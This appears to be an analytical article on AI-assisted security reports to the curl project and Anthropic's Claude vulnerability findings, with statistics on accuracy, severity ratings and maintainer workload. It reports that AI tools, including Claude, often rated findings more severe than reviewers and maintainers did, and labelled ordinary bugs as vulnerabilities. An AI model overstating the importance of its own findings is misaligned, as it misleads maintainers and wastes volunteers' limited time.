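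Good AI-assisted reports began to arrive while the slop continued. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the first accurate one came from Google's Big Sleep team in August. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser. His two later lists and others from the security company Aisle brought the total past 400.

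Low-quality AI-written reports, or "slop", took up so much time that curl ended its bug bounty. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl received seven submissions in 16 hours shortly before the decision. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, the slop almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at about 15% to 16%.

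That is the same share as in the bounty's first six years, but Stenberg called the quality of the 2026 reports "way higher than ever before". The improvement is in the reports that the maintainers didn't confirm.

| Verdict | First six years of the bounty | Earlier in 2026 | Anthropic's 45 claims, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | About 15% | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 20% | About 43% | 80% |
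| Neither | 65% | About 42% | 9% |

The share of reports that identified a real fault of some kind therefore rose from 35% to almost 60%. The 2026 column is approximate because it combines two averages from different parts of the year. Some reports in its bottom row may also have been accurate, because several people now often report the same flaw.

### When anyone can write a convincing report

A good vulnerability report used to take knowledge and effort. Someone who could name the right function and explain clearly what was wrong with it usually understood the code. People with false claims found it harder to write a good report, so the quality of the writing helped maintainers decide what to take seriously, although it never proved that a claim was true.

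In an invented example, 15 of 100 reports are true. If 80% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones are well written, a maintainer gets 29 well-written reports, of which 12 (41%) are true. Only three of the 71 badly written ones (4%) are true. If everyone uses an LLM, all 100 reports are well written and 15% of them are true. The likelihood ratio of good writing has fallen from 4 to 1, so the maintainer can no longer use it to help judge whether a report is true. If LLMs also lead people to submit another 200 false reports because writing them is easier, the share of true ones falls to 5%.

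The confirmed share at curl fell by about the same amount, but this doesn't prove that easy access to polished writing caused the drop. Nobody measured how well polish used to separate true reports from false ones. Stenberg also suspects that researchers had already found the easiest flaws, and thinks more people were exaggerating their findings.

He believes the prospect of money was a large part of the problem too. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that pay for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that those projects were receiving about as many reports as before, or slightly fewer. People could use LLMs to seek money from those projects as well, so something else must have made curl a favourite target, perhaps that it is better known.

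### Signals that are harder to fake

The project first asked people whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports from a talk by Stenberg that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used it. Bans didn't work because anyone could open a new account the next day, and HackerOne's reputation scores failed for the same reason. People submitting reports also had a financial reason to call everything critical, so their severity ratings didn't help either.

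A working reproduction, a test that triggers the fault on the maintainer's own computer, is much more useful than good writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires one in its own bounty programme and may close theoretical reports written by AI. Stenberg says that building a reproduction used to be a hard part of the reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. Reproductions are now almost as easy to produce as good writing, but they haven't lost their value in the same way, because a maintainer can run the test, and it should fail if the fault doesn't exist. The maintainer still has to confirm that the test uses the software as a real application would.

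The 45 claims in November came from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The reports included reproductions, and nearly all of them described real faults, but most of these faults were ordinary bugs. A reproduction can prove that an unusual combination of settings makes curl misbehave, but not that anyone would use that combination or that an attacker would gain anything from it.

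A reporter's record is harder to fake, because somebody has already checked the claims in it. Rogers had sent the project one accurate report before his first long list, and the maintainers worked through that list within a couple of days. AISLE, which has an interest in advertising its results, counts 24 accepted code changes and five published vulnerabilities at curl before the bounty closed. By autumn 2026 the number of vulnerabilities had reached 35, more than any other group or person had found in curl. A good record is a reason to read the next report sooner, but that report may still be wrong. Prioritizing reports by record also puts newcomers with a genuine finding at a disadvantage.

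A proposed fix shows that the reporter has thought about the code, and it saves work if it is right. Some of OSS-Scanner's fixes were almost exactly right, but more often curl's maintainers had to work out the solution themselves. One report had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who accepted its fix because it looked professional would have created the vulnerability the report described.

Stenberg's remaining complaint about the writing is that AI-written reports are too long. They now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He prefers reports that open with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem. That paragraph takes little time to write, but the person has to understand the finding to write it well.

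### Experts check Claude's findings

The largest set of checked AI findings comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and initially gave access only to selected organisations. It also used the model to search open-source software and hired six outside security firms to check the results. The firms reproduce each finding, decide whether it is real and rate its severity.

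| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8%) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (91% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94% of those reviewed) |
| Fixed by the projects | 97 | 629 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026), which covers several Claude models.

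Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the firms didn't review a random sample. As of May, the model had rated about 27% of its candidates critical or high, but these made up roughly nine in ten of those reviewed. The 94% therefore can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. A random sample of a few hundred would give a much better estimate.

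Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November, 3,225 (63%) also went without this outside review. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, though some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

"Valid" is also a broad category. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and findings that a project is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is normally out of an attacker's reach. Such definitions matter a lot at curl, where 91% of the 45 claims from OSS-Scanner were right if every real fault counts, but 11% were if only vulnerabilities that the maintainers accept count.

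The maintainers' standard for what counts as a vulnerability also changes. They had recently decided to reject more of the least serious claims, so a year earlier they might have confirmed more than five of the 45. In a weekly email in April, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding it was just a bug.

Some companies have checked findings in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The research group Epoch AI says Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. A fix is stronger evidence than an outside firm's approval, because it shows that the people who know the code best thought the problem was worth their time. Anthropic's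 dashboard shows few fixes, but the other findings may still be real, since writing and releasing a fix can take weeks or months.

### Agreement on severity

Anthropic also compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms. The ratings matched on 88% of 1,868 findings and were within one level of each other on 97.9%.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
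|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The 88% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that rated every finding "high" would have agreed with the firms 65% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the "critical" label, the one most likely to make a team drop its other work. When Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times out of four.

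The choice of findings probably raised the agreement as well. The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report after a firm's review, and Anthropic prefers to report serious ones, so a finding that a firm lowers from high to low is less likely to be included. The May results support this. By then, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they kept 1,094 of them (69%) at those levels. The equivalent figure in the November comparison is 96%. Claude's ratings may have improved in the meantime, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the increase is due to improvement and how much to selection.

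Maintainers agree with Claude much less often than the firms do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written about five months into the project, compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, and doesn't say how many findings the comparison included. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude can't see. This is plausible, since curl, for example, doesn't use CVSS and judges each flaw partly by comparing it with recent ones.

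Garrity also doubts that more than 90% of the reviewed findings are valid, because Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker because a withdrawn finding may still be real. Anthropic withdraws an entry when somebody already knew about the flaw, or when an edit to its details creates a new entry.

### What a false report costs

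At curl, three or four people look at each report, and each spends 30 minutes to three hours on it, so one report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work. When 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the maintainers had to read 19 other reports for each one that did, which took 29 to 228 hours. At 15%, they read fewer than six others, which would take 9 to 68 hours if each report still took as long to check. Many of those others also reveal a bug worth fixing.

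Wrongly dismissing a report can do far more harm, because the flaw stays unfixed in billions of devices. The flaw that Anthropic reported in September could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Spending 228 hours to avoid missing a flaw like that is clearly justified. But it was the first flaw that curl had rated high-severity since October 2023. Nearly all the others were low or medium, and Stenberg thinks some of the least serious ones pose almost no risk to users. For these, checking even a true report may take more time than the flaw justifies.

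The maintainers can't tell whether a report is real until they read it. Some of them have only about three hours a week for curl, so one difficult report can take up all of a volunteer's time for the week. Seven reports a week would take the team between 10 and 84 hours. False reports also delay work on real ones. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to send findings more slowly because they need more time to fix them.

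curl's break in July 2026 was an extreme way of making reports wait. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no harm from it, but he accepted that nobody could yet be sure. A delayed or dismissed report is also less likely to be lost than it once was. In etn.se's *New problem*, the maintainer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, describes receiving the same flaw several days in a row. A flaw that one maintainer dismisses will probably come back from someone else. Unfortunately, attackers can find it just as easily.

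Nobody knows how often maintainers dismiss a real vulnerability. The published figures count the reports they accepted, and a wrongly rejected report looks the same as any other rejected report. Because curl publishes many of the reports it rejects, outside experts could review a random sample of them for mistakes. Its new public process is a partial check, since anyone can now dispute the verdict on a less serious report.

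### Did maintainers' trust keep up?

Stenberg quickly came to value good AI-assisted reports. In July 2025 he was writing about slop. Within weeks of receiving Rogers's first list that September, he called its contents "truly awesome findings" (quoted by Willison in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*). When curl announced the end of its bounty, he knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. He seems to have based his trust in particular people and tools on their results rather than forming one opinion about AI.

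Stenberg's team took longer to change its habits. In October 2025, he found GitHub's Copilot mostly disappointing as a reviewer of new code, and curl didn't use it. By May 2026, the project was using Copilot and another AI tool alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes.

People who didn't read the reports were also slow to trust them. In autumn 2026, users were still telling Stenberg to ignore the slop, more than six months after it had nearly disappeared. Following their advice would have meant ignoring real vulnerabilities. By late November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than the bounty had produced in its first six years.

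Curl's maintainers trusted an accurate report more than a claim about a powerful new model. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to search curl and sent the maintainers five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, they accepted one, with low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, although he praised AI code analysers in general and noted that he had tested only one project. Four months later, Anthropic's scanner led to the discovery of the most serious curl flaw in almost three years. Despite Stenberg's doubts about the company's publicity, the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours.

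These posts are one person's account, and Stenberg also uses them to ask companies for funding. But he publishes the counts behind his opinions, and outsiders can read the 45 reports from November and the verdict on each. He judged those reports to be of high quality but thought they classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Almost all of the findings were true, but he says curl may reconsider taking part if OSS-Scanner keeps sending such trivial ones.
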